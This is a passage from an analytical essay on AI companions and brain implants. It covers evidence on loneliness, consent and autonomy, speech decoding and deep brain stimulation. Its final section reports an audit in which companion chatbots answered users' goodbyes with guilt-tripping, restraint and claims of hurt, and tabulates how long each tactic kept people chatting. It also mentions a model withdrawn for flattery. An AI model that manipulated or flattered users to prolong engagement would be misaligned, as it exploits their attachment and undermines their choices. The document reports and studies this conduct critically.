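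The benefits of companions are smaller and harder to measure. The best evidence of these benefits comes from experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). In one, people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 points among those who talked to the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. These results exclude about half of the 601 recruits because they failed comprehension checks, but including most of them did not change the findings.

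In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it. Loneliness also declined from day to day in both groups, but no faster in the chatbot group, so there was no sign that the relief from each conversation accumulated.

Other trials have found no lasting benefit. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, but a supportive chatbot worked no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play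 word games for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health.

Research on older people is just as mixed. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* pooled ten studies and found a mild to moderate reduction in loneliness of 0.35 on a standardised scale, but *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials with 190 participants and found no significant effect. *Digital bridges to social connection* found that robotic pets reduced loneliness and conversational robots did not, though it had only two studies of each. Perhaps something other than conversation makes an artificial companion comforting, at least in a care home.

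There is also some weak evidence of harm. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of the chatbot service Character.AI twice, about a year apart. Of the 439 who answered both times, those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing. The associations were small, and because the survey measured all three at once, people may have turned to chatbots because they were already unhappy and had little company.

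An AI companion can probably make a person less lonely for an evening, but nobody has shown that it makes them less lonely in general. Defenders of adult choice think the evening is enough, since adults do not have to prove that novels or television cure loneliness before enjoying them. Texting another student works better, but that does not help a user who is awake at three in the morning with nobody to text.

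### Agreeing to a system that adapts

The case for adult choice depends on consent, and a system that adapts makes consent harder to give. A patient who agrees to have her appendix removed knows what the surgeon will do. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* explains that a patient with an implant that detects and halts seizures does not consent to each activation. This need not trouble her, since she wants every seizure stopped. The lack of consent would matter if the device learned to do things she had not foreseen, as the hypothetical implant did when it made patient X euphoric.

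Future devices may combine neural and intimate access. In *An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy*, Goldblum, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe that current implants can detect impending seizures and missed medication but cannot tell the patient. They want implants to learn from patients and teach them how their behaviour affects their illness. This could be very useful to someone with uncontrolled epilepsy. It would also give her a device that monitors her brain and talks to her about how she lives.

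Influence may change the preferences by which a person later judges it. If a woman says after a year that she is delighted with her implant, her delight may result from the stimulation. Her approval beforehand is no better evidence, because she did not yet know what life with the implant would be like.

Consent can't require knowing exactly how one will change, or nobody could consent to going to university. Students expect their tastes and opinions to change but cannot say in advance how. Their consent is good enough because they know roughly what kind of change to expect and what the teaching is for, and they can leave. A person can consent to adaptive influence in the same way if she knows what the system is designed to achieve and which parts of her mental life it may alter. A patient can know this about an implant that suppresses seizures, but a user of an AI companion who agrees to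 "personalisation" does not know it if nobody has told him that the company selects replies to keep him talking.

### Mania or immobility

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a Dutch case report by Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man with a deep brain stimulator for advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons implanted the electrodes, he went into hospital with mania that the stimulation had caused and a mood stabiliser did not relieve. He was chaotic and megalomaniac, had run up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. Adjusting the stimulator restored his judgement but made his movement so bad that he could not leave his bed. His doctors found no setting that avoided both problems, so he had to choose between them.

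A patient with brain stimulation could live in a nursing home with a clear mind if it was turned off, or on a psychiatric ward if it was left on, manic but able to move and look after himself. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, when they considered him competent. He chose the ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

He gave up much of his future autonomy with this choice, yet it is hard to see who else should have made it. He had also lived in both conditions, so he knew far more about the options than most patients who sign a consent form. But the case counts against relying on consent given at the start. He had been receiving stimulation for three years when he was admitted, so a trial of a few weeks might not have revealed the problem.

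In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) use his case to argue that doctors should routinely offer to ask such patients about further treatment both with the stimulator on and with it off. They also consider patients who are competent in both states but decide differently in each. They imagine Ruth, whose stimulator controls her Parkinson's disease but lowers her mood, and who also has bowel cancer. With the device on, she prefers a simple operation that would leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder one that might remove it. Meier and D'Sa propose five ways to settle such a conflict.

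| Approach | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice she makes in her usual state | She will probably live with the result in that state | Her settings may change later |
| Follow her latest choice | She has had the most time to think | She may have made it in a state she is seldom in |
| Follow her earliest choice | She often makes it in her usual state | She has had the least time to think, and the law lets her change her mind |
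| Show her the reasons she gave in each state and ask again | Doctors learn the most about what she wants | It takes a lot of time, and she may still disagree with herself |
| Redesign the treatments until she chooses the same one in both states | The conflict disappears | Doctors can rarely do this, and it may leave her little choice |

Meier and D'Sa do not say whether the patient's stimulated or unstimulated self should prevail, because that would require a theory of which self is authentic. Switching the device off does not settle the question, since she may have come to regard the device as part of who she is. She also has no neutral position from which to compare the two states, because she is always in one or the other.

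### An implant she had to give up

Patient R, who lost her seizure-warning implant, is Rita Leggett, an Australian woman. She barely left her house before she got the implant, according to Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. The device gave her enough warning to leave the hairdresser's and get safely into bed before a seizure. "We became one," she says of the device in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a magazine article about the trial.

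*Embodiment and Estrangement*, a study of participants in the first human trial of such an implant, reports opposite reactions from two of them. Patient 6 said that with the device "I found myself", while for Patient 3 it intruded on his or her sense of self. Both had agreed to much the same thing, and nobody could have told them beforehand how they would feel.

Leggett's case also shows that consent to ending a treatment can be as doubtful as consent to starting it. A volunteer who promises at the outset to return an implant when the trial ends has never had the confidence that the device will give her, so she cannot know what she is agreeing to give up. Holding her to that promise is at least as questionable as holding someone to consent they gave before an implant changed their mood. The liberty argument gives her only limited help, because Dore-Horgan and Douglas defend a right against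 interference and leave open whether anyone must pay for the technology. A company that stopped supporting an implant could therefore say that it had not interfered with anyone.

### Companions that companies withdrew

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexually inappropriate content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company then tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, worldwide. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and rejection, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

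*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the share of forum posts about mental health rose fivefold after the update, from 0.13% to 0.65%. That is still fewer than one post in a hundred, on a forum where the most devoted users gather. De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed 101 users from such forums and found that they felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. Surveys like this show that users can become deeply attached, but they don't measure how common such attachment is.

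OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It became the default model in May 2024, and most users lost access at once when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. After protests under the hashtag #Keep4o, OpenAI restored it within days for paying users. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became emotional, whichever model the user had picked. It also reports that GPT-4o remained available to developers, but that on 17 February OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT and kept an older one from November 2024.

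*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first protest, written by only 381 accounts. In about 27% of the posts, users expressed attachment to the model, and in 13% they said they depended on it for work. Many objected most to losing the choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found attachment in 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English ones during the first 48 hours.

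Defenders of adult choice see these episodes as people losing something they valued because a company, or a regulator worried about children, decided for them, while critics see proof of dependence. Users' distress doesn't show which view is right, because people miss addictive products such as cigarettes as well as good friends. Users' preference for GPT-4o may have come partly from its flattery. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the model in April 2025 for being too flattering, and later presented GPT-5 as an improvement because it encouraged less unhealthy emotional reliance. Even if flattery did play a part, that would not entitle OpenAI to dismiss users' grief. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) notes that people often hide such grief because they expect others to judge them for it.

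### Conditions for consent

An advance directive lets people state while they are competent what should happen if they later are not. It would suit patients like the Dutch man, who could say before surgery how much mania they would tolerate. It would not help Ruth, because she is competent whether her stimulator is on or off, and in England and Wales an earlier decision cannot bind a competent patient. Users of AI companions could have something similar, such as a closing time or a ban on the companion pleading with them, which they set in the morning and cannot undo that night. A day's delay before any change took effect would leave the final decision with the user.

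Reviewing an influence while it is switched off works well for deep brain stimulation because most effects on the mind fade within hours. It works less well for psychiatric patients, since switching the stimulation off could cause them extreme distress or put them in danger, and Meier and D'Sa insist that competent patients may refuse. Attachment to an AI companion takes far longer to fade. After a day without the companion, someone may want it back simply because they miss it, so a useful review would probably require weeks without it. Someone other than the companion would also need to ask the questions.

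Easy exit is the simplest condition and the most important one for companions. Many people already leave without much trouble. Among people who replied four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 22% of the chatbot group had used Replika again, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing. But the trial's participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do may find it harder to stop. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 108 of 439 participants had quit Character.AI within about a year, but heavy users were more likely to stay.

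People also need protection when a company ends a service they rely on. *The GPT-4o Shock* recommends gradual changes, clear retirement dates and a period in which the old and new models run side by side. Two weeks' notice is short for a relationship that may have lasted more than a year. People with implants need much more protection because they cannot switch to a competitor. Before surgery, there should be an agreement on who will maintain the device, and who will pay for that, if the manufacturer fails.

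Minors need special rules because the argument from adult choice does not apply to them. Their preferences are still forming, so they have a less settled outlook from which to judge how an AI companion is affecting them. It is difficult to protect them without also restricting adults. Replika, for example, removed a feature worldwide after an order about Italian users. OpenAI instead estimates users' ages and is developing a version of ChatGPT for those over 18, on the principle of "treating adults like adults". For medical treatment, which would include a brain stimulator, the law in England and Wales presumes that people over 16 can decide for themselves. The difference in age is defensible because a doctor must explain the risks and obtain informed consent before operating, whereas a teenager can start confiding in a chatbot without talking to anyone.

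## What neural devices can read and change

Ienca and Andorno base their case for new rights on the direct access that neurotechnology gives to the brain, while Douglas's test of sensitivity to reasons applies to both electrodes and sounds. The dispute is over whether influence through the brain differs in kind from influence through words. The answer depends partly on what devices can do. They are much better at reading some things than most people assume, and much worse than assumed at changing others.

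### From neural activity to text

Speech implants are the most capable reading devices. They are for people whose paralysis has made their speech unintelligible. One user, known to researchers as T15, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly two years of his use of the implant.

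When T15 tries to speak, his cortex still produces commands for his lips and tongue, and the electrodes pick up the firing of nearby neurons. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns the latest activity into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English, plus silence. A language model, which estimates how likely words are to follow one another, then searches a 125,000-word vocabulary for sequences that fit those sounds. After he finishes, a large language model rescores the best candidate sentences. The highest-scoring one appears on a screen, and a synthetic voice resembling his own can read it aloud.

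T15 used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. When researchers gave him sentences to say, the system got over 99% of the words right. In his own conversation, he rated 53.3% of 183,060 sentences as completely correct and fixed another 12.9% himself, so about a third kept at least one error. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one wrong word makes a whole sentence count as incorrect and he often ran several sentences together. But Card and colleagues accept that the system was less consistent in free conversation than in tests.

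### Whose sentence it is

The language model is there because the neural signal is noisy. In simplified form, the system scores each candidate sentence by multiplying how well it fits the signal by how likely it was in the first place:

P(sentence | signal) ∝ P(signal | sentence) × P(sentence)

Suppose a patient wants to discuss his inheritance and tries to say "I need my will." The recording is poor and fits "will" only 1.5 times as well as "pill", but "I need my pill" is 20 times as common in the language model's training text. Together, these make "pill" about 13 times as likely (20 ÷ 1.5), so the screen shows "I need my pill." If a clearer recording had fitted "will" 100 times as well, "will" would have been five times as likely (100 ÷ 20).

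The first three words of that sentence are the patient's, and the last word reflects what other people usually say. A nurse reading it has no reason to suspect a mistake, as she would if the screen showed gibberish. T15's errors could be just as fluent. He rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only "mostly correct".

In *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of speech implants, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) want developers to report how much of the output comes from the neural signal and how much from the language model. They regard a system as a co-author if it paraphrases its user or predicts how a sentence will continue. That seems right, but we still hold politicians to what they say when speechwriters helped write it, because they can strike out a line. A patient's claim to authorship likewise depends on how easily he can reject a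 sentence. One implant user, T15, could correct the text by looking at buttons on the screen, but somebody more tired, or in a fast conversation, might let a wrong word stand.

Systems can rely less on prediction. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes an implant that turns neural activity directly into a voice. Listeners choosing from six sentences picked the right one 94% of the time, but those transcribing what they heard got a median of 44% of the words wrong. Compared with systems that rely more on prediction, this one produces speech that is more clearly the user's own but less likely to be understood.

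The problem grows as the signal carries less of the message. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, imagine a system that detects only a pattern associated with frustration. A language model then uses context to decide whether the person wants help, is in physical discomfort or would like to do something else. They call the resulting loss "agency erosion in translation". They report no experiment, but their argument identifies a way for a device that only reads neural signals to influence its user. For example, a company could make its language model slightly more likely to add a brand name to a vague request for a drink. The user would hear himself ask for that brand in his own voice and might well accept it. Nobody has reported a company doing this.

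### Inner speech

T15 was trying to speak, so his implant was reading something he meant to express. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether such implants can also pick up words that people say only in their heads. The four participants all had implants and either had ALS or had suffered a stroke. T15 was one of them. In the motor cortex, imagining a word produced a weaker version of the pattern that appeared when the person tried to say it.

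Three participants imagined saying sentences shown on a screen while a decoder translated their brain activity into words in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, it got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. Two of the participants also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates from 26% to 54%. These results are usable for someone who finds attempted speech exhausting, and participants preferred imagining the words because it took less effort.

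The implants also picked up words that nobody had asked for. One participant, T12, memorised a row of three arrows and then reproduced it with a joystick. While she waited to respond, researchers could partly decode the arrows from her speech cortex, apparently because she was repeating "up, right, up" to herself. They could not do this when she had to remember only one arrow or a shape made of lines. In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoder's numbers tended to rise as they counted. The researchers had restricted its output to number words, so this result does not show that it could detect whatever the participants were thinking.

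Kunz and colleagues then asked people to think about things such as a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish. Better electrodes might make accurate decoding of free thought possible, though Kunz and colleagues point out that some thinking may not take the form of words.

A decoder trained only on attempted speech could still decode inner speech better than chance, so an implant might voice something its user meant to keep private. Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. In one, they trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked on recorded data but had not yet been tried live. In the other, the system stayed locked until the user thought of a keyword. It detected the keyword with 98.75% accuracy, but only one participant, T12, tested it. Both safeguards protect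 users from accidental disclosure, but whoever controls the software could switch them off.

According to *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), implant research has settled the question of whether inner speech can be decoded. That is true of words people deliberately say to themselves, but not of a wandering mind. Neuralink has since moved towards a product. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that a trial participant with ALS demonstrated silent speech through the company's implant in March 2026, but that the company had published no peer-reviewed accuracy figures.

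Researchers have also reduced the amount of training that a new user needs. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe a decoder for attempted speech that learned from six people and then adapted to another with fewer than 200 sentences, getting under 7% of words wrong. This is good news for patients, but it also weakens the familiar reassurance that nobody can decode someone's brain activity without hours of that person's help.

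### Reading what someone means to say

In *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, Sankaran and Chiong (2026) think the important question is whether a device reads signals that carry communicative intent. A person who speaks English and Chinese has one concept of a woman but moves their mouth differently to say the word in each language. Implants in the motor cortex read signals closely related to those movements, and these signals are strong mainly when someone is trying to speak. A decoder that works on concepts reads activity that also occurs when a person listens, watches a film or thinks in private.

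Such decoders exist, although at a much earlier stage. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe one that used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and about 16 hours of scans from each of three people. It recovered the gist of stories they heard or imagined, and of silent films they watched without trying to say anything. But the method needs a hospital scanner and a cooperative subject, and its output is a paraphrase that depends heavily on a language model.

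Sankaran and Chiong reject limiting research to the motor cortex because some strokes and some forms of ALS damage the speech areas there, so those patients may need a decoder that works on meaning. They also acknowledge that the findings on inner speech blur the distinction between the two approaches. *Promises but Also Perils* (2026), a reply to them, adds that a method developed to restore speech can later be used for other purposes, whatever its inventors intended.

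### Scanners, headsets and wristbands

Reading brain activity from outside the skull is improving too. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, reports that a system using magnetic brain scans reconstructed sentences that healthy volunteers had memorised and were typing, with 29% of characters wrong on average. The volunteers were moving their fingers, so the system could use motor signals, and the scanner is much less portable than a headband.

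Consumer EEG headsets still give only rough estimates of states such as stress or focus, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that muscle movements easily disrupt the signal. But a rough estimate is enough to time the terms for a moment when the student is stressed or unfocused. Two sleep headbands already on sale, FRENZ and Elemind, monitor brain activity and play sounds in response.

Claims that a headset can turn thoughts into text deserve more suspicion. Khajehnejad and colleagues call open-vocabulary decoding from EEG disputed, because a language model can produce plausible sentences with little information from the brain. Some tests have also fed the model the correct previous words while it predicted the next one. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), by Jo, Yang and colleagues, found that such models performed about as well on random noise as on brain recordings, so the language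 model was supplying nearly the whole sentence.

Meta's wristband is more reliable because it has the easier task of reading electrical activity in the forearm muscles, which reflects commands the brain has already sent. In *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (2025), Kaifosh, Reardon and colleagues report that people whose data had not been used to train the system could write about 21 words a minute by moving their fingers as if holding a pen. For now, such a wristband is closer to a keyboard than to a mind reader, although patterns of movement could presumably reveal tiredness or a tremor.

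### Deep brain stimulation

Speech implants read brain activity but, as *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026) notes, they send no stimulation back to the user, unlike deep brain stimulators. For Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually place a stimulator's electrodes in or near the subthalamic nucleus, a structure the size of a small bean that helps hold back movements. A generator in the chest sends well over a hundred electrical pulses a second. The nucleus is also part of circuits for mood and motivation, so current meant to treat a patient's tremor can reach those circuits too.

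Adaptive stimulators are closed-loop systems. In many people with Parkinson's disease, a brain rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second grows stronger when movement is stiff and slow, and the stimulator can raise the current in response. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods in four patients who did not know which they were receiving. Adaptive stimulation roughly halved the time patients spent with their most troublesome symptom.

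Mood is harder to track. *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (2021) describes the treatment of one woman with a brain implant. Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues first had to find a pattern of brain activity that accompanied her symptoms. Each time the implant detected this pattern, it stimulated another part of her brain for a few seconds, and her depression lifted. A study of one patient cannot show how often this would work, or how much of her improvement came from the timing of the stimulation.

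Brain stimulation can change mood quickly. In *Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation* (1999), Bejjani, Damier and colleagues describe a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no psychiatric history. When doctors tested one contact on her electrode, she began to cry and said she no longer wanted to live, though nothing had happened to make her sad. The despair disappeared within 90 seconds after they turned off the current.

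Effects on impulse are more mixed. In *Hold Your Horses*, Frank, Samanta and colleagues (2007) gave fewer than 20 patients choices between options of similar value. People normally slow down for such choices, but these patients sped up with stimulation on. Lhommée, Wojtecki and colleagues (2018) found a different pattern in everyday behaviour. They analysed 251 patients in the EARLYSTIM trial, who had been randomly assigned to stimulation with drugs or drugs alone. After two years, problems such as gambling and compulsive shopping had lessened in the stimulation group and worsened in the drugs-only group. The likely reason is that stimulation let patients reduce their dopamine drugs, which also alter motivation and can cause such behaviour.

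### How often personality changes

The evidence on sense of self comes mainly from small interview studies. In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006), Schüpbach, Gargiulo and colleagues reported that 19 of 29 patients felt unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. Lewis, Maier and colleagues (2015) asked directly about changes in patients' personalities, and 6 of 27 patients and 10 of 23 caregivers reported one. De Haan and colleagues (2017) interviewed 18 people who had received stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and some of those who had changed said they had become more themselves.

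Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) think that ethicists have exaggerated the effects of deep brain stimulation on personality, identity and autonomy. They reviewed more than 1,500 articles on the treatment for *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*. Discussion of these effects had grown quickly, but few of the articles contained first-hand evidence, and much of that evidence came from single cases. The researchers do not deny that some patients change, and they call for better ways to measure those changes.

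The figures of 66% and 22% cannot both be the frequency of personality change, and they probably measure different things. A man who can suddenly walk again, no longer needs his wife to dress him and takes half as much medication may well feel unfamiliar to himself even if the current has not directly affected his personality. Caregivers in the second study noticed changes twice as often as patients did, perhaps because they saw something the patients could not, or because their own lives had changed too. Researchers could learn more by assessing personality before surgery and then comparing patients with the stimulation on and off, without telling them which. Stimulation can markedly alter some people's mood and behaviour, but nobody will know how often it alters their personality until researchers make these comparisons in large groups.

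### Stimulation through the skull

Non-invasive stimulation is weaker and easier to stop. Magnetic stimulation uses a coil held against the head to induce a current in the cortex beneath it, and psychiatrists use repeated sessions to treat depression. Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, which makes neurons slightly more or less likely to fire. The equipment is cheap enough for home use, but results from trials are mixed. In a ten-week trial of home stimulation by Woodham, Selvaraj and colleagues (2024), which included 174 people with depression, about 45% of those who received real stimulation recovered, compared with 22% of those who received a sham. In a trial of 210 people by Borrione, Cavendish and colleagues (2024), home stimulation did no better than the sham.

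Focused ultrasound may eventually matter more than magnetic stimulation. Several beams of sound, or one curved beam, converge at a point inside the head, where the pressure alters the activity of neurons. Surgeons use it at high intensity to destroy tissue, but at low intensity it leaves tissue intact and can reach deep structures that magnetic coils cannot reach precisely. In *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound to the Right Prefrontal Cortex Improves Mood* (2020), Sanguinetti, Hameroff and colleagues gave 48 volunteers either 30 seconds of ultrasound or a sham. Those who received the ultrasound rated their mood as better within half an hour, though the effect was modest. If ultrasound can reliably reach the circuits that deep brain stimulation reaches, the need for surgery will no longer limit who can have those circuits altered.

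### Beliefs and preferences to order

No device is known to have implanted a specific belief or product preference in a person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe covert steering of choices as a risk but report no case of it. Current stimulators make whole circuits more or less active. A belief that one brand of coffee is better than another presumably depends on fine connections spread across the brain, which nobody knows how to write.

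However, several experiments come closer than that suggests. The magnetic stimulation study that Ienca and Andorno cite, by Holbrook, Izuma and colleagues (2016), also found that participants reported weaker religious belief after a reminder of death. The study had fewer than 40 participants, and it shifted the strength of attitudes they already held. Camus, Halelamien and colleagues (2009) used magnetic stimulation on hungry volunteers and found that they bid less money for snacks. This effect is commercial, but it lowered the value of snacks in general and favoured no brand.

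Deep brain stimulation has accidentally produced at least one very specific preference. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) describe a Dutch patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had never cared much about music. Some months after the stimulation began, he heard Johnny Cash on the radio and was soon listening to almost nothing else. When the stimulation stopped, he went back to his old favourites. The stimulation seems to have made him more open to loving some music, and Cash was the singer he happened to hear.

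Researchers have also deliberately changed people's preferences with a device that only reads brain activity. In *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region Led to Opposite Emotional States* (2016), Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues showed volunteers a neutral face, then a disc on a screen, and asked them to make the disc bigger by somehow controlling their brain activity. A bigger disc earned them more money. The volunteers didn't know that the disc grew when activity in one brain region resembled the pattern for faces they liked or, in another group, faces they disliked. After several days, the first group liked the trained faces more and the second group liked them less. The groups were small, the changes were slight, and days of MRI scanning would be impractical for marketing. Still, the researchers used closed-loop feedback to shift preferences in a direction they had chosen,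 without giving the volunteers a reason to change.

### Parity and the direct route

In *Neuroethics* (2007), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that an intervention is not worse merely because it changes the brain. The strong version of his parity principle relies on the extended mind thesis, which holds that things outside the head can be part of the mind. Other things being equal, altering the notebook that Otto uses as his memory is then on a par with altering his brain. The weak version does not rely on that thesis. It holds that our reasons for objecting to a change in someone's brain count equally against a change in her surroundings, to the extent that they apply there. If secret brain stimulation is wrong because the victim cannot assess it, a secretly chosen smell that she cannot assess is wrong for the same reason.

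Bublitz and Merkel (2014) reject parity in *Crimes Against Minds*. They object to direct interventions because a drug or an electrode changes the machinery with which a mind processes what it perceives. The woman whose electrode made her despair illustrates their point. If someone had told her that her illness was hopeless, she could have doubted it or asked another doctor, but the current changed the state of mind in which she would have done so. They also hold that people need some freedom to influence one another through speech, and nobody has a comparable interest in stimulating a stranger's brain.

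The distinction between direct and indirect interventions fits the experiment with faces poorly. The intervention was indirect, since the volunteers received everything through their eyes and no device stimulated them. But seeing the disc did not help them judge how it was affecting them. The weak parity principle handles this case better because it depends on whether they had a chance to assess the influence, and they had none. The Johnny Cash case is difficult for both sides because the electrical current and the song worked together.

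Bublitz and Merkel assume that people can generally control the effects of what they perceive better than the effects of stimulation. Researchers could test this part of the dispute with consenting participants by producing equally large changes in mood or choice through different means, such as magnetic stimulation, an honest argument and an emotional plea.

| Test | Result that would support a difference in kind | Result that would support parity |
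|---|---|---|
| Warn people about the influence beforehand | The warning weakens the argument and the plea but not the stimulation | The plea works as well after a warning as the stimulation does |
| Show people afterwards that they had no good reason to change | They change back, unless stimulation caused the change | The effects of the plea persist too |
| Ask people what influenced them | They identify words but not stimulation | They fail to identify the plea's effect as well |

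The most likely outcome is mixed: the honest argument stops persuading people once they learn that its premises are false, but some pleas and images keep influencing them, much as electrical stimulation does. That would favour the weak parity principle, because there would be important differences between kinds of speech as well as between speech and stimulation. If people resisted every kind of speech better than they resisted stimulation, Bublitz and Merkel would have good grounds for treating direct intervention in the brain as special.

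How long an effect lasts would be a poor measure of how serious an intervention is. The despairing woman recovered within 90 seconds, but a cruel remark can stay with someone for years, so words would often count as more serious. No experiment could rebut the argument from free speech either. Even if a companion's plea and a pulse of ultrasound each kept a man up for the same half hour and he could resist neither, the ultrasound could be banned without restricting anyone's speech, but a ban on the plea would have to define which words it forbids.

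## What companion systems do to users' choices

The man who stays up because his companion says it hurts when he leaves is an invented example, but companion apps do send such messages, and researchers have tested how people respond. Their results bear on a dispute over whether emotional closeness weakens deliberation. Critics of companions think it does, and that an attached user weighs a companion's words less carefully than a stranger's. Defenders think closeness only makes the conversation pleasant, and that staying up to talk is no more troubling than staying up to finish a novel.

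People on both sides of the debate often confuse three effects a companion may have: keeping people in a conversation longer, making them attached to the companion, and changing what they believe. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. A cliffhanger can keep viewers watching without making them fond of the channel, and people can love a friend while ignoring his opinions on politics.

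### Twelve hundred goodbyes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user says goodbye to a chatbot. In three collections of chatbot conversations, only 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell. But farewells were more common in longer conversations, and among the most engaged users the share exceeded half. A company can therefore treat a goodbye as a sign that a user who likes the product is about to leave.

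The researchers audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified the replies, 200 for each app. They judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. They found no manipulative replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

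Published figures for the overall rate differ. An early draft of the paper gave 43%, and the closing discussion in the latest version, from October 2025, still gives "nearly half". The counts in that version give an average of 37.4% across five apps, excluding Flourish. With Flourish included, the rate is 374 of 1,200 replies, or about 31%. None of these is the rate users encounter in practice, because the audit weighted every app equally, regardless of how many people used it.

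Each conversation began with a new account, a new character or a fresh chat, so the apps sent these pleading replies to users with whom they had little or no history. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether developers had asked for the replies or they had emerged in training. Flourish's record at least suggests that a companion app can operate without them.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five messages taken from the audit. Participants could then click a button to leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

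| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the reply (average) | Seconds stayed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A friendly goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hinting that the user will miss something | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraining the user | "No, you're not going", with a grab at the arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
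| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complaining that it is too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claiming to be hurt or abandoned | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3.2% | – | – |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics. All five tactics the researchers tested made people stay longer and write more. De Freitas and colleagues put the largest effect at up to 14 times as many messages, although their reported averages give nearly 16. Both multiples make the effect sound bigger than it was, because people who got a friendly goodbye wrote almost nothing afterwards. The hint kept people for about 82 extra seconds on average, and the claim to be hurt, which is closest to the man's case, kept them for about 26. The experiment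 had a ten-minute limit, so it could not have shown anyone losing half an hour.

### Why people stayed

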